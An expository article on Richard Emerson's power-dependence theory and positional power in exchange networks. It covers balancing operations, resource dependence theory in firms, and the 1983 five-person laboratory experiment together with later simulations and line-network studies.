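# Power-Dependence Theory and Positional Power in Exchange Networks

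## Power as a feature of relations, and the five-person network used as an example

The American sociologist Richard Emerson published power-dependence theory, an account of social power, in 1962. Its central idea is that one actor has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. An actor can be a person or a group, such as a firm or a state. Sociologists later tested the theory in the laboratory on exchange networks, in which actors have opportunities to trade and a trade in one relation affects trade in another. Economists study the same networks, and according to *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009), the two disciplines have often reached similar results independently. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews how measures of an actor's place in a network have been applied to corporate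 control, global value chains and technology supply.

In a town with only one lender, households that need credit to mend a roof or replace a van cannot get it from anyone else. Each household needs the lender far more than the lender needs any one household, so the lender can ask for a high rate and awkward collateral and will mostly get them. The lender need not be the richest party in town, since a landowner with ten times its assets who makes no loans has no such hold on these households. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) used nearly the same case, a loan agent on whom a whole community of home builders relies for capital, and called it the familiar monopoly situation.

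### Power over whom

People in the town will probably say only that the lender is powerful. Emerson thought this way of talking had damaged research because it treats power as a personal attribute, like height, and so leads researchers to identify a community's power holders, rank them, and call the ranking the power structure. He endorsed Raymond Wolfinger's review, which criticised Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) on these points. Emerson himself objected that "X has power" is vacant until the speaker adds over whom.

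A lender illustrates Emerson's view that power is a feature of relations. It has a great deal of power over a household with no other source of credit and none over a retired couple who own their house and don't need a loan. In other relations it may be the weaker party. Suppose the lender can put pressure on a local builder who owes it money, the builder can put pressure on a landlord who has nobody else to repair his boilers, and the landlord can put pressure on the lender, whose only branch is in his building. Each has power over one of the others and is subject to the third, so the three can't be ranked from most to least powerful. Emerson remarked that power relations are frequently intransitive in this way. X can have power over Y, and Y over Z, without X having power over Z.

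He also drew the stronger conclusion that skills, personal traits and possessions such as wealth have no place in a general theory of power, because their importance varies endlessly from one relation to the next. Taken literally, that goes too far. What a lender owns does matter, for example, because with no money to lend it has no power over anyone. The defensible part of the claim is that a possession gives power only through someone else's need for it and lack of other sources. Abeltino and colleagues give the example of a country that used to divide its trade between partners B and C but comes to rely on B alone. Its total trade can stay about the same, so a table of trade volumes would show little change, but B now has power over the country that it did not have before.

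People can still call the lender powerful in ordinary conversation, as shorthand for a list of the people who depend on it, provided that somebody could write out the list. Emerson allowed that power may extend across a limited set of relations, but he doubted that "generalized power", with no relations specified, meant anything when taken literally. He also warned that what looks like general power may only be reputation.

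### Potential and use

Emerson defined A's power over B as a potential, the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. A lender that charges everybody a modest rate, out of kindness or habit, still has power over its borrowers, because it could charge more and they would have to pay. Power becomes visible only when A demands something that goes against what B wants. Emerson did not limit it to one kind of demand, so a lender's power over a borrower might show in the interest rate or in a job at the borrower's shop for the lender's nephew.

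Power use is the share of the gains that an actor actually obtains, which may be larger or smaller than the actor's power would suggest. A strong but lenient lender may charge the same rate as a weak one, so the rate alone is not enough to tell which lender is stronger. An actor in a poor position may also do well for a while because the other side bargains badly or has not noticed its own advantage.

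The theory is hard to test because it is about potential power, while an observer can count only the use of power. A theorist could explain away any disappointing result by saying that the actor had power but chose not to use it. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying positions instead of people. If a position in a network gives an advantage, then different people who occupy it should on average do better than people in other positions, whatever their temperament or skill. Positional power is power that comes with a position and passes to whoever fills it. Testing for it requires an exact way to describe positions.

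### Nodes, links and positions

Most of the vocabulary comes from graph theory. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, some pairs of which are joined by links (mathematicians usually call these "edges"). In *Networks, Crowds, and Markets*, Easley and Kleinberg (2010) call two nodes neighbours if a link joins them. They define a path as a sequence of nodes in which each consecutive pair is linked, and its length as the number of links in it. The degree of a node, in its simplest form, is its number of neighbours. When links have values, such as volumes of trade, Abeltino and colleagues add up those values instead.

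In the network of trading opportunities in the lender's town, the lender is a node linked to every household, and each household has a degree of one. The path between any two households has a length of two and runs through the lender.

The layout of a drawing doesn't change the graph it shows. Easley and Kleinberg draw the Arpanet of December 1970, the 13-site forerunner of the internet, once over a map of the United States and once as a loose arrangement of dots. Both drawings show the same graph because the same sites are linked. A node in the middle of the page need not be central in the network.

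In the study of exchange networks, two nodes occupy the same position if removing either one would leave the same structure. Removing any one household from the lender's town leaves a lender with one fewer household, so all the households share a position. Removing the lender leaves only households with no links, so the lender has a position to itself. A theory of positional power needs a definition like this one, which does not depend on names or personalities.

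### One trade per round, and the outside option

The households are in a weak position because they go without a loan if they refuse the lender's terms. Suppose a loan for a new roof is worth $1,000 to a household after repaying the principal. If no one else will lend, the lender can charge a fee of nearly $1,000 and still leave the household slightly better off than with a leaking roof. Now suppose a second lender opens two towns away. It charges $300, and the journey and paperwork cost the household another $100. The household can now gain $600 without the local lender, who therefore cannot charge more than $400. The local lender has lost power over the household, although it has as much money as before and is just as good at its business.

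The $600 is the household's outside option, the best it can get if the present deal fails. Writers on exchange networks also call this a player's alternative. Emerson used the same idea when he pointed out that an employee with other job openings depends less on the current employer, provided that taking one of those jobs costs little. As with the roof, one has to subtract the costs of the alternative.

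The town lender can serve every household if it has enough money, so the households do not compete with each other. Most work on exchange networks uses a tighter rule, under which each actor can complete at most one trade per round. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) calls this the "1-exchange rule". Under this rule, a second partner never brings a second deal in the same round and is useful only as someone to turn to, or threaten to turn to, when the first partner asks for too much. People who share a partner also become rivals, because if one closes a deal with that partner, the other must look elsewhere. Anyone who finds no partner is excluded and ends the round with nothing.

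Rivalry of this kind can leave both rivals with nothing. In a lecture example from MIT OpenCourseWare, one seller has a single item that two buyers each value at 1. At any price below 1 both buyers want the item, so the market clears only at a price of 1. The seller's payoff is 1, and both buyers get nothing, including the one who buys. Each buyer's outside option is zero, because the seller can always go to the other buyer.

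With more actors, an outside option becomes harder to value, because its value depends on what everybody else would do. Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, show the problem with four traders in a line, W, X, Y and Z, where each neighbouring pair has one unit to divide. W is bargaining with X, while Y has a deal with Z that gives Y two thirds. X tells W that if the talks fail, X will offer Y a little over two thirds and keep nearly a third. An established method of calculation holds everybody else's deal fixed, which makes X's outside option a third.

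Rong and Tang do not find X's threat credible. Once X has broken with W, X and Z are rivals for a single partner, Y, like the two buyers in the previous example. Z would accept less rather than lose the deal, so X would have to offer Y more, and Y would end up with the whole unit. By this reasoning, X's outside option is zero. Deciding which method better describes how people bargain requires evidence, but both start from the network, in which W has no other neighbour and so no threat to make.

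### The five-person network

The example used from here on is a five-person network from a 1983 study by the sociologists Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi. The five people are labeled D, E1, E2, F1 and F2. D can trade with E1 and E2, E1 can also trade with F1, and E2 can also trade with F2. Each of these four pairs can divide 24 points if the two agree on a split, such as 12 and 12 or 17 and 7. F1 and F2 can also trade with each other, but they have only 8 points to divide. Each person can complete only one trade per round.

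| Position | Who occupies it | Possible partners, with the points to divide |
|---|---|---|
| D | D | E1 (24), E2 (24) |
| E | E1 and E2 | D (24), the F on the same side (24) |
| F | F1 and F2 | the E on the same side (24), the other F (8) |

The table has three rows because the network has three positions, as the removal test confirms. Without E1, the others form a line from D to E2 to F2 to F1, with links of 24, 24 and 8 points. Without E2, they form a line with the same values in the same order, so E1 and E2 share a position. Removing D leaves a line with the 8-point link in the middle, and removing either F leaves a line with three 24-point links. These differences all come from the 8-point link between F1 and F2. If F1 and F2 also had 24 points to divide, the network would be a ring of equal links, every removal would leave the same line of four, and all five people would share one position.

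Each of the five people can trade only once per round, so they can make at most two deals, and at least one person goes without. Who is left out depends on which pairs agree. Everyone has two possible partners, and so has an alternative when negotiating with either one. When F1 negotiates with E1, F1's alternative is to divide 8 points with F2. When D negotiates with E1, D's alternative is E2 and E1's is F1, and either trade would give the pair 24 points to divide.

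F1 and F2 clearly have the worst alternatives, but it is less clear whether D or the two Es should do best. D is at the centre of the 24-point links. Without the poor link between F1 and F2, the network would be a line with D in the middle, and any path from one side to the other would pass through D. E1 and E2 are off to the sides. But D and each E have exactly two good partners, and the points on their links add up to 48 in each case. Any reason to expect D to do better than the Es, or the Es to do better than D, must therefore come from something other than the number and value of their own links.

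## Emerson's theory: power as the other side's dependence

In the five-person network, F1 needs E1 more than E1 needs F1, because E1 has the better alternative. Emerson built a general theory from differences like this one. In his terms, A depends on B if B's actions help A reach A's goals. A's dependence rises with A's "motivational investment" in those goals, or how much A wants them, and falls with their availability to A outside the relation. Emerson used "goals" in the broadest sense, to cover anything from oil to emotional support, including rewards that people get from a relation without consciously seeking them.

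He wrote Dab for A's dependence on B, and Pab for A's power over B, which again means the resistance that A could overcome. Every relation then has a pair of equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

In Emerson's theory, each side's power is the other side's dependence. He wrote that dependence is directly proportional to investment and inversely proportional to availability, but he meant only the direction of each effect. He thought that only research could establish how the two combine. He saw that investment and availability are much like demand and supply, but he preferred to speak of dependence because the term also applies to relations between playmates, parents and children, and nations that have signed a treaty.

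The two determinants are enough to work out the balance of power between F1 and E1, but not between D and E1, whose alternatives look equally good. Emerson thought that what happens in one relation depends on the whole network around it, and he expected graph theory to help with complicated cases. In 1962 he considered only small networks.

### Power in a balanced relation

A relation is balanced if the two sides depend on each other equally. Emerson defined A's power advantage as Pab minus Pba, which is negative if B is stronger, and the cohesion of the relation as the average of Dab and Dba. He thought the definition of cohesion could be refined. Either measure can change without the other. For example, on an invented scale from 0 to 5, two casual friends might have a dependence of 1 on each other, and two inseparable friends a dependence of 5. Both relations are balanced, but the first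 has a cohesion of 1 and the second 5.

Emerson's example of an inseparable pair was Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, accomplices in a notorious 1924 murder. Each could get the other to do things that no casual friend would do, and Emerson thought one might even describe such people as controlled by the relation itself. A balanced relation can therefore involve a great deal of power on both sides, though neither has more than the other.

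He made the same point with children at play. A and B are each other's only playmates, enjoy playing equally, and take turns choosing the game. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. Suppose that, on the invented scale, A and B each depended on the other at a level of 4, and A's dependence on B now drops to 2. B's power over A also drops to 2, while A's power over B stays at 4 because B needs A as much as before. Before C arrived, A had the same power over B, but B's equal power over A balanced it.

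Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, perhaps without either child understanding why. B goes without a playmate more often, so B agrees to A's proposals more often, and A notices that B does.

### Four ways to reduce an advantage

B's dependence on A is now 4 and A's dependence on B is 2. The gap closes if B's dependence falls or A's rises. Each party's dependence has two determinants, so there are four ways to close the gap, which Emerson called balancing operations.

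| Whose dependence changes | Through need | Through availability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| B's falls | Withdrawal: B comes to want A's company less | New sources: B finds other playmates |
| A's rises | Giving status: A comes to want more of what B supplies | Coalition: A can no longer turn to C instead of B |

Withdrawal is a change in B's motivation. After enough frustration, B loses interest in playing with others and takes up something solitary. Emerson expected this when circumstances block the other operations, and he suspected that the low aspirations of people in oppressed castes have a similar origin.

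B can also look for new playmates. If B makes friends with C, each of the three children has two playmates and the network is balanced. If B befriends a fourth child instead, the line of friendships grows longer, which balances some relations but not the network. Emerson inferred that power networks tend to close, and that borrowers who face a single lender are ready to welcome another. He mentioned the Hopi, whose kinship system spreads a child's dependence over many "mothers", though he did not claim that the Hopi arranged their families for that purpose.

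Giving the stronger party status makes it need the weaker one more. Emerson explained this operation with groups, but the children illustrate it too. B might admire A's football skills and always let A be captain. B is submitting in a way, but if A comes to enjoy the admiration, B has something to withhold. Emerson thought prestige especially suitable because recipients value it highly and it is easy to give.

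In a coalition, B and C agree to play with A together or not at all. Emerson distinguished this carefully from a friendship between B and C. If the two merely become friends, A is still a separate playmate for each of them, whereas in a coalition they deal with A as one actor. New friendships reduce the power of the stronger child, and a coalition increases the power of the weaker ones. It works only if B and C can both enjoy what A has to offer. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a request for this operation. (He numbered it fourth in the body of the paper and, by a slip, third in his closing list of results.)

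On the invented scale, withdrawal or a new friend would leave each child's dependence at 2, and status or a coalition would leave it at 4. A has no advantage in either case, but the children depend on each other twice as much at 4.

Emerson distinguished all four from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values or methods so that obeying hurts less. For example, a factory that has to accept a large customer's low price might find a cheaper way to make the goods, or child B might learn to like the games that A insists on. B is then happier but still has no other playmate, so B is just as exposed to A's next demand. Cost reduction also occurs in balanced relations, where Emerson thought it deepened the tie.

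### Status in a group of five

Emerson next treated a whole group as one actor. For a group of five people, he considered only the five relations between the group and each member, not the ten between pairs of members. He assumed that a member's status amounts to the group's dependence on that member, that other groups also want the most valued members, and that all five start out equally keen to belong. The most valued member therefore has the best alternatives and depends on the group least. The numbers in his table are hypothetical. The version here gives each member's dependence on the group, with the group's power advantage over the member in brackets.

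| Member | Group's dependence on the member | At the start | After the group gives status | After low-status members withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most valued | 5 | 1 (−4) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Second | 4 | 2 (−2) | 4 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Third | 3 | 3 (0) | 3 (0) | 3 (0) |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 (+2) | 4 (+2) | 2 (0) |
| Least valued | 1 | 5 (+4) | 5 (+4) | 1 (0) |

At first the group is at risk because the members it needs most are the most likely to leave. Giving them prestige or extra pay makes them depend on the group for something they would not get as newcomers elsewhere, which removes their power advantage. The two least valued members still depend on the group more than it depends on them, until they come to value it less. Emerson expected only groups whose membership rarely changes to reach the last column. If new people keep joining at the bottom, the group stays at the middle stage, where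 he expected a lot of striving for status.

In the middle stage, members' dependence on the group runs 5, 4, 3, 4, 5 from top to bottom, so the group should have most power over the people at the two ends. Emerson reported, in a few lines on two experiments, that conformity was high at both ends in groups with turnover. Highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too, which fits the idea that a group uses status to keep people who could leave.

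Emerson used this idea to explain prestige. He suspected that a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, rather than because pitching matters more, and that over time people come to regard scarce roles as important.

### Authority as the backing of a coalition

Emerson defined a group's norms as the demands that a coalition of its members makes on any one of them. Some norms apply to everybody, while others, which he called role-prescriptions, apply only to whoever does a certain job. Children in a play group keep forming and dissolving coalitions, and he thought that norms emerge when these coalitions become stable, so that everybody knows who would side with whom over a given act.

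For Emerson, authority is power that a group lends to the holder of a role. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would support the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car. The coalition that gives the dean power therefore also limits it and obliges the dean to use it for the group. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had instead described legitimation as something rulers do to justify their rule. Emerson replied that the process is essentially the same, because a ruler who appeals to God or the will of the people is still mobilising collective support against challengers.

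### Definition or finding

The equation Pab = Dba might be true by definition, in which case no experiment could count against it. Emerson introduced it as a premise. He defined A's power by the resistance A can overcome and B's dependence by B's wants and alternatives, so in principle the two could differ. But a literal equality is hard to check because resistance and dependence have no common unit. Emerson also declined to say how to measure either, on the ground that each research situation needs its own measures.

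Emerson defined goals so broadly that his theory can be made to fit any outcome. If a child obeys another who seems to offer nothing, an observer can always suppose that the child gets some unconscious reward and is therefore dependent. The remedy is to establish what people want and what alternatives they have before observing who gives way to whom. Emerson partly did this in his own experiments, where he used conformity to indicate the group's power and found that it rose with members' investment in the group and fell with their acceptance in other groups.

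In a stricter laboratory test, reported in *The value of exchange*, the sociologist Linda Molm and her co-authors found that people used their power over one partner more as the value of what they could get from others increased. The effect was about as strong as that of having more alternative partners, and it held whether people negotiated their exchanges or simply did things for each other. Experiments therefore support the direction of both of Emerson's determinants, but the exact equality between one side's power and the other's dependence remains a postulate.

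### Threats

A mugger clearly has power over his victim, and Emerson's terms can be made to cover the case. The victim wants to stay alive, the mugger decides whether that happens, and no one else is around to help. In a footnote, Emerson claimed that his idea of dependence took in most or all of the bases of power listed by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, a list that includes coercion. But the mugger differs from the town lender in an important way, because the victim would be better off without the mugger, while the households would be worse off without the lender.

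The political scientist Baldwin took up this problem in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978). He criticized the sociologists Peter Blau and George Homans, who had also explained social life as exchange, but did not discuss Emerson. Blau limited exchange to rewards and power to threats, to distinguish a customer who buys a ring from a gangster who takes it at gunpoint. He rejected a broader notion of exchange partly because he feared it would make his theory a tautology. Homans was willing to analyse "your money or your life" as an exchange. Baldwin wanted a concept of power that covered both the purchase and the robbery, as long as the analyst also recorded whether A used rewards or punishments.

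Baldwin showed that threats and offers can be hard to tell apart. A doctor who tells a dying patient the price of a life-saving operation presents a choice between money and life, as a mugger does, but few people would call that a threat. Much depends on what the victim expects. People held for a long time by hijackers sometimes thank them for sparing their lives, because they had begun to expect to die. Emerson could reasonably treat a mugger and a lender alike when asking how much each can extract, but he would still need a baseline, the victim's situation without the mugger, to say which of them supplies anything.

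Baldwin conceded that some influence cannot be described as exchange. If A secretly turns up the heating so that B takes off a sweater, A has changed what B does without offering or threatening anything. The case falls outside Emerson's account too, since A makes no demand and B does not resist.

Another of Baldwin's arguments raises a problem for Emerson's subtraction. Suppose A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard. Deciding which of them has more power requires a common measure for the two tasks, and outside markets with money there usually isn't one. Baldwin concluded that theorists should not build an imbalance into the definition of power. Emerson had not done so, since he allowed for power on both sides, but his power advantage is a difference between two quantities. It therefore has a definite size only where something like points or money puts both quantities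 on one scale. Elsewhere, at most the direction of the advantage is clear.

Molm (2010) spent ten years comparing equivalent structures of reward power and punishment power. If coercion were only another form of dependence, an advantage in the ability to punish should produce as much power use as an advantage in the ability to reward, but its effects were much weaker. People in every position rarely used coercion, which Molm took to be the immediate reason for the weak effects. In *The effects of coercion*, she traced this restraint to fear of loss, dependence on the other party and norms of fairness.

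These results concern people who also reward each other in a continuing relation and so have something to lose by punishing, unlike a mugger who will never see his victim again. Firms that trade repeatedly are in such a relation. Gundlach and Cadotte, in *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction*, simulated a market channel and found that partners used coercive strategies less often when their joint dependence was greater. Contrary to the prediction, a larger power advantage did not lead to more threats and punishments.

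### Which operation will occur

Emerson gave no general rule for predicting which of the four balancing operations will follow an imbalance. He wrote that it depends on the conditions of the concrete case. A critic can object that the theory then fits any outcome. If the weaker party loses interest, finds another partner, flatters the stronger party or organises, one of the four operations has occurred. If none of these happens, the analyst can point to cost reduction or say that something blocked the operations.

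Emerson's conditions narrow somewhat which balancing operation to expect. He expected withdrawal when the other operations are unavailable, coalitions only where the weaker parties can share the benefit, and status rewards for members who could easily leave. It would also count against the theory if weaker parties regularly responded to an imbalance by cutting off their own alternatives. But Emerson assumed, and did not show, that imbalance creates tension that tends to reduce it. The stronger party has good reason to prevent that reduction, and it can keep a rival supplier out or refuse to deal with a coalition. Research on firms bears on this more directly than playground examples do, because firms leave records of how they responded to dependence.

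### From persons to organisations

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding book of resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's account of power to firms. According to Wry, Cobb and Aldrich's *More than a Metaphor* (2013), they added that a firm's environment consists of other organisations with interests of their own, and identified money and physical goods, information, and legitimacy as the resources that matter most. Since the organisations that supply these resources often want incompatible things, a firm cannot survive by meeting all their demands.

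*Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) illustrates mutual dependence with General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume anywhere else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors. Davis and Cobb also rank the tactics a dependent firm can use from least to most constraining: keeping alternative suppliers, joining an association, forming a joint venture, putting a representative of a powerful supplier or customer on its board, and merging.

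Several of these correspond to Emerson's operations. Keeping alternative suppliers is a search for new sources, and an association can act as a coalition. Offering a board seat resembles giving status, because it gives the stronger organisation a stake in the weaker one's survival. A merger goes further than Emerson's four operations, because it turns the two parties into one firm and leaves no relation between them to balance.

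The evidence for this programme was mixed. Early studies found that mergers between industries were more common where the industries traded with each other, as Pfeffer and Salancik expected. Davis and Cobb caution that these were correlations between industries, which need not hold for firms. The early data also appeared to show competitors sharing directors, which American law has forbidden since 1914, probably because the industry category was so wide that it included companies as different as DuPont and Avon. By the 1990s, firms rarely invited major suppliers onto their boards, and executives tended to think it a bad idea. Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book up to 2011. They judged the vast majority of the citations ceremonial, but found that the hypotheses others drew from the theory had mostly held up.

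Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, attributed part of the trouble to the concept of interdependence, which combined two things that Emerson had kept separate. If one pair of firms depend on each other at 5 and 1, and another pair at 3 and 3, the sum is 6 in both pairs, but only the first has a power advantage, of 4. They called the difference power imbalance and the shared level mutual dependence, which correspond to Emerson's power advantage and cohesion.

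They then studied mergers and acquisitions between industries among American public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. Davis and Cobb explain that a weak firm has a strong motive to absorb the partner it depends on, but a merger needs both sides to agree, and the stronger firm would be giving up an advantageous position. If the two need each other about equally, neither has such a position to protect. The result runs against Emerson's assumption that imbalance tends to correct itself, at least where the correction requires the stronger party's consent. The weaker firm can still look for another supplier without that consent.

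The distinction also changes how much benefit to expect from a power advantage. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied the purchasing relationships of two large American car makers and found that a manufacturer did worse when its suppliers depended on it more than it depended on them, contrary to their expectation. Joint dependence improved the manufacturer's performance, partly because the two sides worked together more and exchanged better information. Piskorski proposed that a power advantage can backfire because the stronger side gets a larger share of each deal, but resentment over fairness makes deals less frequent. If the two sides depend heavily on each other, the stronger side can lose more from the missed trade than it gains from its larger share. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 fit this prediction, though Davis and Cobb's warning about industry data applies here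 too.

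## Laboratory experiments: the best-placed actor is not the most central one

Firms differ in size, wealth and negotiating skill as well as in their alternatives, so it is hard to tell from industry data how much of an advantage comes from position alone. In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign people to positions at random, so an earnings difference that recurs across groups must come from the positions.

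Most laboratory work on negotiated exchange follows the design of the 1983 study that the five-person network comes from, according to *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the experiments (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016).

### The procedure

Each person sits alone at a computer terminal and keeps the same position throughout the session. In every round, people exchange offers and counteroffers with their possible partners about how to divide a fixed number of points. When two people agree, they keep their shares and cannot trade again until the next round. If they don't agree before time runs out, they get nothing from each other. At the end, the experimenter pays everyone according to the points they have earned.

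Suppose E1 asks D for 14 of their 24 points, and D offers 12. F1, whose only alternative is a poor deal with F2, offers 13 to E1. E1 accepts, and D must turn to E2, if E2 has not already settled with F2.

In the 1983 experiment, participants knew only about their own possible partners. The participant at D did not know that D was in the middle, and the participant at E1 did not know how poor F1's alternative was. Cook and her co-authors withheld this information to limit the influence of people's wish for equal outcomes, which Cook and Emerson had seen in a 1978 experiment. Many later experimenters have shown all participants the whole network.

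The isolation also stops people in weak positions from joining forces. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore allowed coalitions in a network of three people with one strong position. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the two weaker people formed coalitions, more often when the imbalance was greater, and that the coalition and the stronger person then divided the profits almost equally. This is good evidence for one of Emerson's four balancing operations, but it also means that the results from the standard design apply to people who cannot organise.

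### Two predictions

In many networks, the most central position also has the best alternatives, so an experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. *Power and Centrality in Social Exchange* (Park and Vasilescu, 2024), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides, works through such a network from the 1983 paper. One person, A, can divide 24 points with any of three others, who have only 8 points to divide among themselves. Each of the three can get 4 points without A, so each gains from any deal with A that gives them more than 4. If one offers A 12 points, another can offer 13, and the bidding can continue until A gets 20. A is also the centre of the network, so a researcher who ranked the positions by centrality would have picked the same winner.

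The two predictions differ for the five-person network. D is in the middle of the 24-point links, at most two steps along them from anyone else, while each E is three steps from the F on the other side. If power increased with centrality, D would earn the most.

Power-dependence theory predicts the opposite. F1 and F2 can get 4 points each by trading with each other, so F1 gains from any deal with E1 that leaves it more than 4, and E1 can hold out for nearly 20. D has to offer E1 as much, because E1 has no reason to take 12 points from D when F1 will give it 19. D can turn to E2, but E2 can get just as much from F2. D therefore ends up with about 4 points, the same as the Fs.

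The 8-point link limits what the Es can get. If they asked for more than 20 points, F1 and F2 would do better to trade with each other. The Es would then have only D to trade with, and D could play them against each other.

### What the 1983 experiment found

Cook and her co-authors ran the five-person network with 100 university students in 20 groups. Each group traded for 27 three-minute rounds, and the researchers analysed the results in blocks of nine rounds. They also compared groups that earned high pay for trading and groups that earned low pay.

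Students in the E positions did best, but their advantage became clear only in the last block. The figures below are averages from that block, and each pair adds up to the 24 points the two people had to divide.

| E's trading partner | E's points | Partner's points | E's points with high pay | Partner's points with high pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15.26 | 8.74 | 17.19 | 6.81 |
| F | 16.18 | 7.82 | 16.91 | 7.09 |

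D gained very little from its central position. In trades with E, D got about one point more than F did, but slightly less than F where the pay was high. This fits the prediction that D and F are equally weak, even though D has two 24-point links and F has only one.

The Es did not reach 20 points. One likely reason is that there was too little time, since their advantage was still growing when the sessions ended. Higher pay also brought them closer to the limit. The experiment supports the predicted order of the positions much better than the predicted amounts.

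Nobody had told the Es that they were in a strong position, and they gained their advantage without seeing the network. Similarly, Emerson expected that a child with a second playmate would come to dominate the first without either child understanding why.

### Why a second partner does not help D

Emerson's second determinant of dependence is how easily an actor can get what it wants elsewhere. The five-person network shows that counting partners is a poor way to measure this. D has two good partners, E1 and E2, but each of them also has an F who has no other good partner and will accept poor terms. E1 also has two good partners, D and F1, but neither of them can get a decent deal without an E. Three people (D, F1 and F2) want to trade with the two Es, so at least one of the three goes without in every round.

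Later experiments with people in a line show the same thing. *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks* (Borch and Girard) reports experiments in which everyone had full information about the network, each link carried 24 points, and each person could trade once per round. The five-person line is the network used here without the 8-point link. In each line, the people next to the ends have two possible partners, one of whom has nobody else to trade with. The table gives what they earned in the first trades of a round, averaged over the last ten rounds.

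| People in the line | Points earned by those next to the ends |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 12.4 |
| 7 | 16.4 |

The people second from the end have two partners in every line, one of whom can trade with nobody else, but their earnings range from almost an equal split to nearly three quarters of the points. Everybody can find a partner in the lines of four and six, while somebody always has to go without a trade in the lines of five and seven.

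In a six-person line, numbered 1 to 6, person 2 is person 1's only possible partner, but person 1 has little reason to give in if person 2 demands 18 points. Person 2's threat to leave is credible only if someone else would let person 2 have 18. The only candidate is person 3, who can get about 12 from person 4 and so has no need to give up that much. In the five-person line, D has no partner like person 4 to fall back on, and D's need for a trade makes E's threat against F credible.

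The partners available to each person also change during a round, as others close their deals. If E2 trades with F2, D and F1 compete for E1, who earned 18.8 points on average in this situation. If E2 trades with D instead, E1 no longer has an alternative to F1, and earned only 13.9 on average. Borch and Girard found that this drop from the 17.5 points of the first trades was statistically significant, although the samples were small.

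### How the advantage builds up

Cook and her co-authors also simulated exchange on a computer, which let them study networks too large for their laboratory. In *Exchange Networks* (Bonacich, 2011), an interactive simulation based on the 1983 paper, actors who go without a trade in one round offer more in the next, and actors who make a trade offer less.

In the five-person network, the rule is enough to give the Es an advantage. Suppose everybody starts by offering an equal split, and D is left without a trade in the first round. D raises its offer, so E1 trades with D in the second round and F1 is left out. F1 then raises its offer to win E1 back. D and the Fs keep taking turns being left out, and whoever is left out offers more the next time. The Es nearly always trade, so they keep offering less. None of the actors needs to know the shape of the network or understand why it is doing well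 or badly.

The 1983 simulations covered networks of 5, 7, 10 and 13 actors, and the Es gained the advantage in all of them. In the three larger networks, D has three E partners instead of two, and each E has one, two or three Fs, respectively. Each E can trade only once per round, so a round can't have more 24-point trades than Es.

| Actors | Number of Es | D and the Fs together | How many of these go without a 24-point trade |
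|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| 13 | 3 | 10 | 7 (70%) |

The last column gives the minimum number of actors who must go without an exchange in any round. Actors who go without raise their offers, so under this rule the Es' advantage should grow fastest in the network of 13 and slowest in the network of 7. D also looks strongest by number of partners in the network of 7, where it has three good partners and each E has two. The third partner slows the growth of the Es' advantage a little, because it adds an E as well as an F, but it does not reverse the advantage.

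Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky (1997), in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, directly tested whether people follow the simulated actors' rule. They found that people lowered their demands more after going without a trade than they raised them after making one. Skvoretz and Zhang (1997), in *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks*, found the same kind of asymmetry in data from five networks. The rule is therefore right about the direction of people's responses, but wrong if it makes the two responses equally large. The asymmetry also suggests that a strong position is an advantage mainly because people in weak positions concede, and less because people in strong ones raise their demands.

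### Positive and negative connection

All these results depend on the rule that each person can trade only once per round. The rule makes an actor's relations what Emerson called negatively connected, meaning that trading in one rules out trading in the other. In Park and Vasilescu's example, two sellers compete for one buyer, and if the buyer gets the item from one seller, the other loses the sale.

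Two relations are positively connected if trading in one requires or helps trading in the other. A wholesaler who sells flour to a baker must first buy it from a mill, so the wholesaler's trade with the mill makes its trade with the baker possible. The baker can get the mill's flour only if the wholesaler passes it on.

Writers on exchange networks do not all use the term "positive connection" in this way. Neuhofer and colleagues call a network positively connected if trade in one relation is independent of trade in another, so that people can trade with several partners in a round. In *Connection and power in centralized exchange networks*, Patton and Willer (1990) put relations that do not affect each other in a separate category called null connection. The difference matters because a person who can make two separate deals is not a go-between.

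Cook and her co-authors expected power to move towards the centre when connections are positive. A modified version of the five-person network can show why. In this version, there is no 8-point link and no limit of one trade per round, and each of the ten pairs of people in the line has a deal worth 24 points if everybody between them passes the goods along. The two traders and all their go-betweens split the 24 points equally. E1 and D then get 12 points each from their deal, while a deal between F1 and F2 is split among five people, who get 4.8 points each.

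| Position | Points from its own deals | Points as a go-between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40 | 24.8 | 64.8 |
| E | 38 | 18.8 | 56.8 |
| F | 30.8 | 0 | 30.8 |

D now does best, as centrality suggested. It is the go-between for four pairs, compared with three for each E. D is also closer to the others on average, so it splits its own deals with fewer go-betweens. The equal split is only an assumption, but it shows how the same links can favour a different position when the rule of trade changes.

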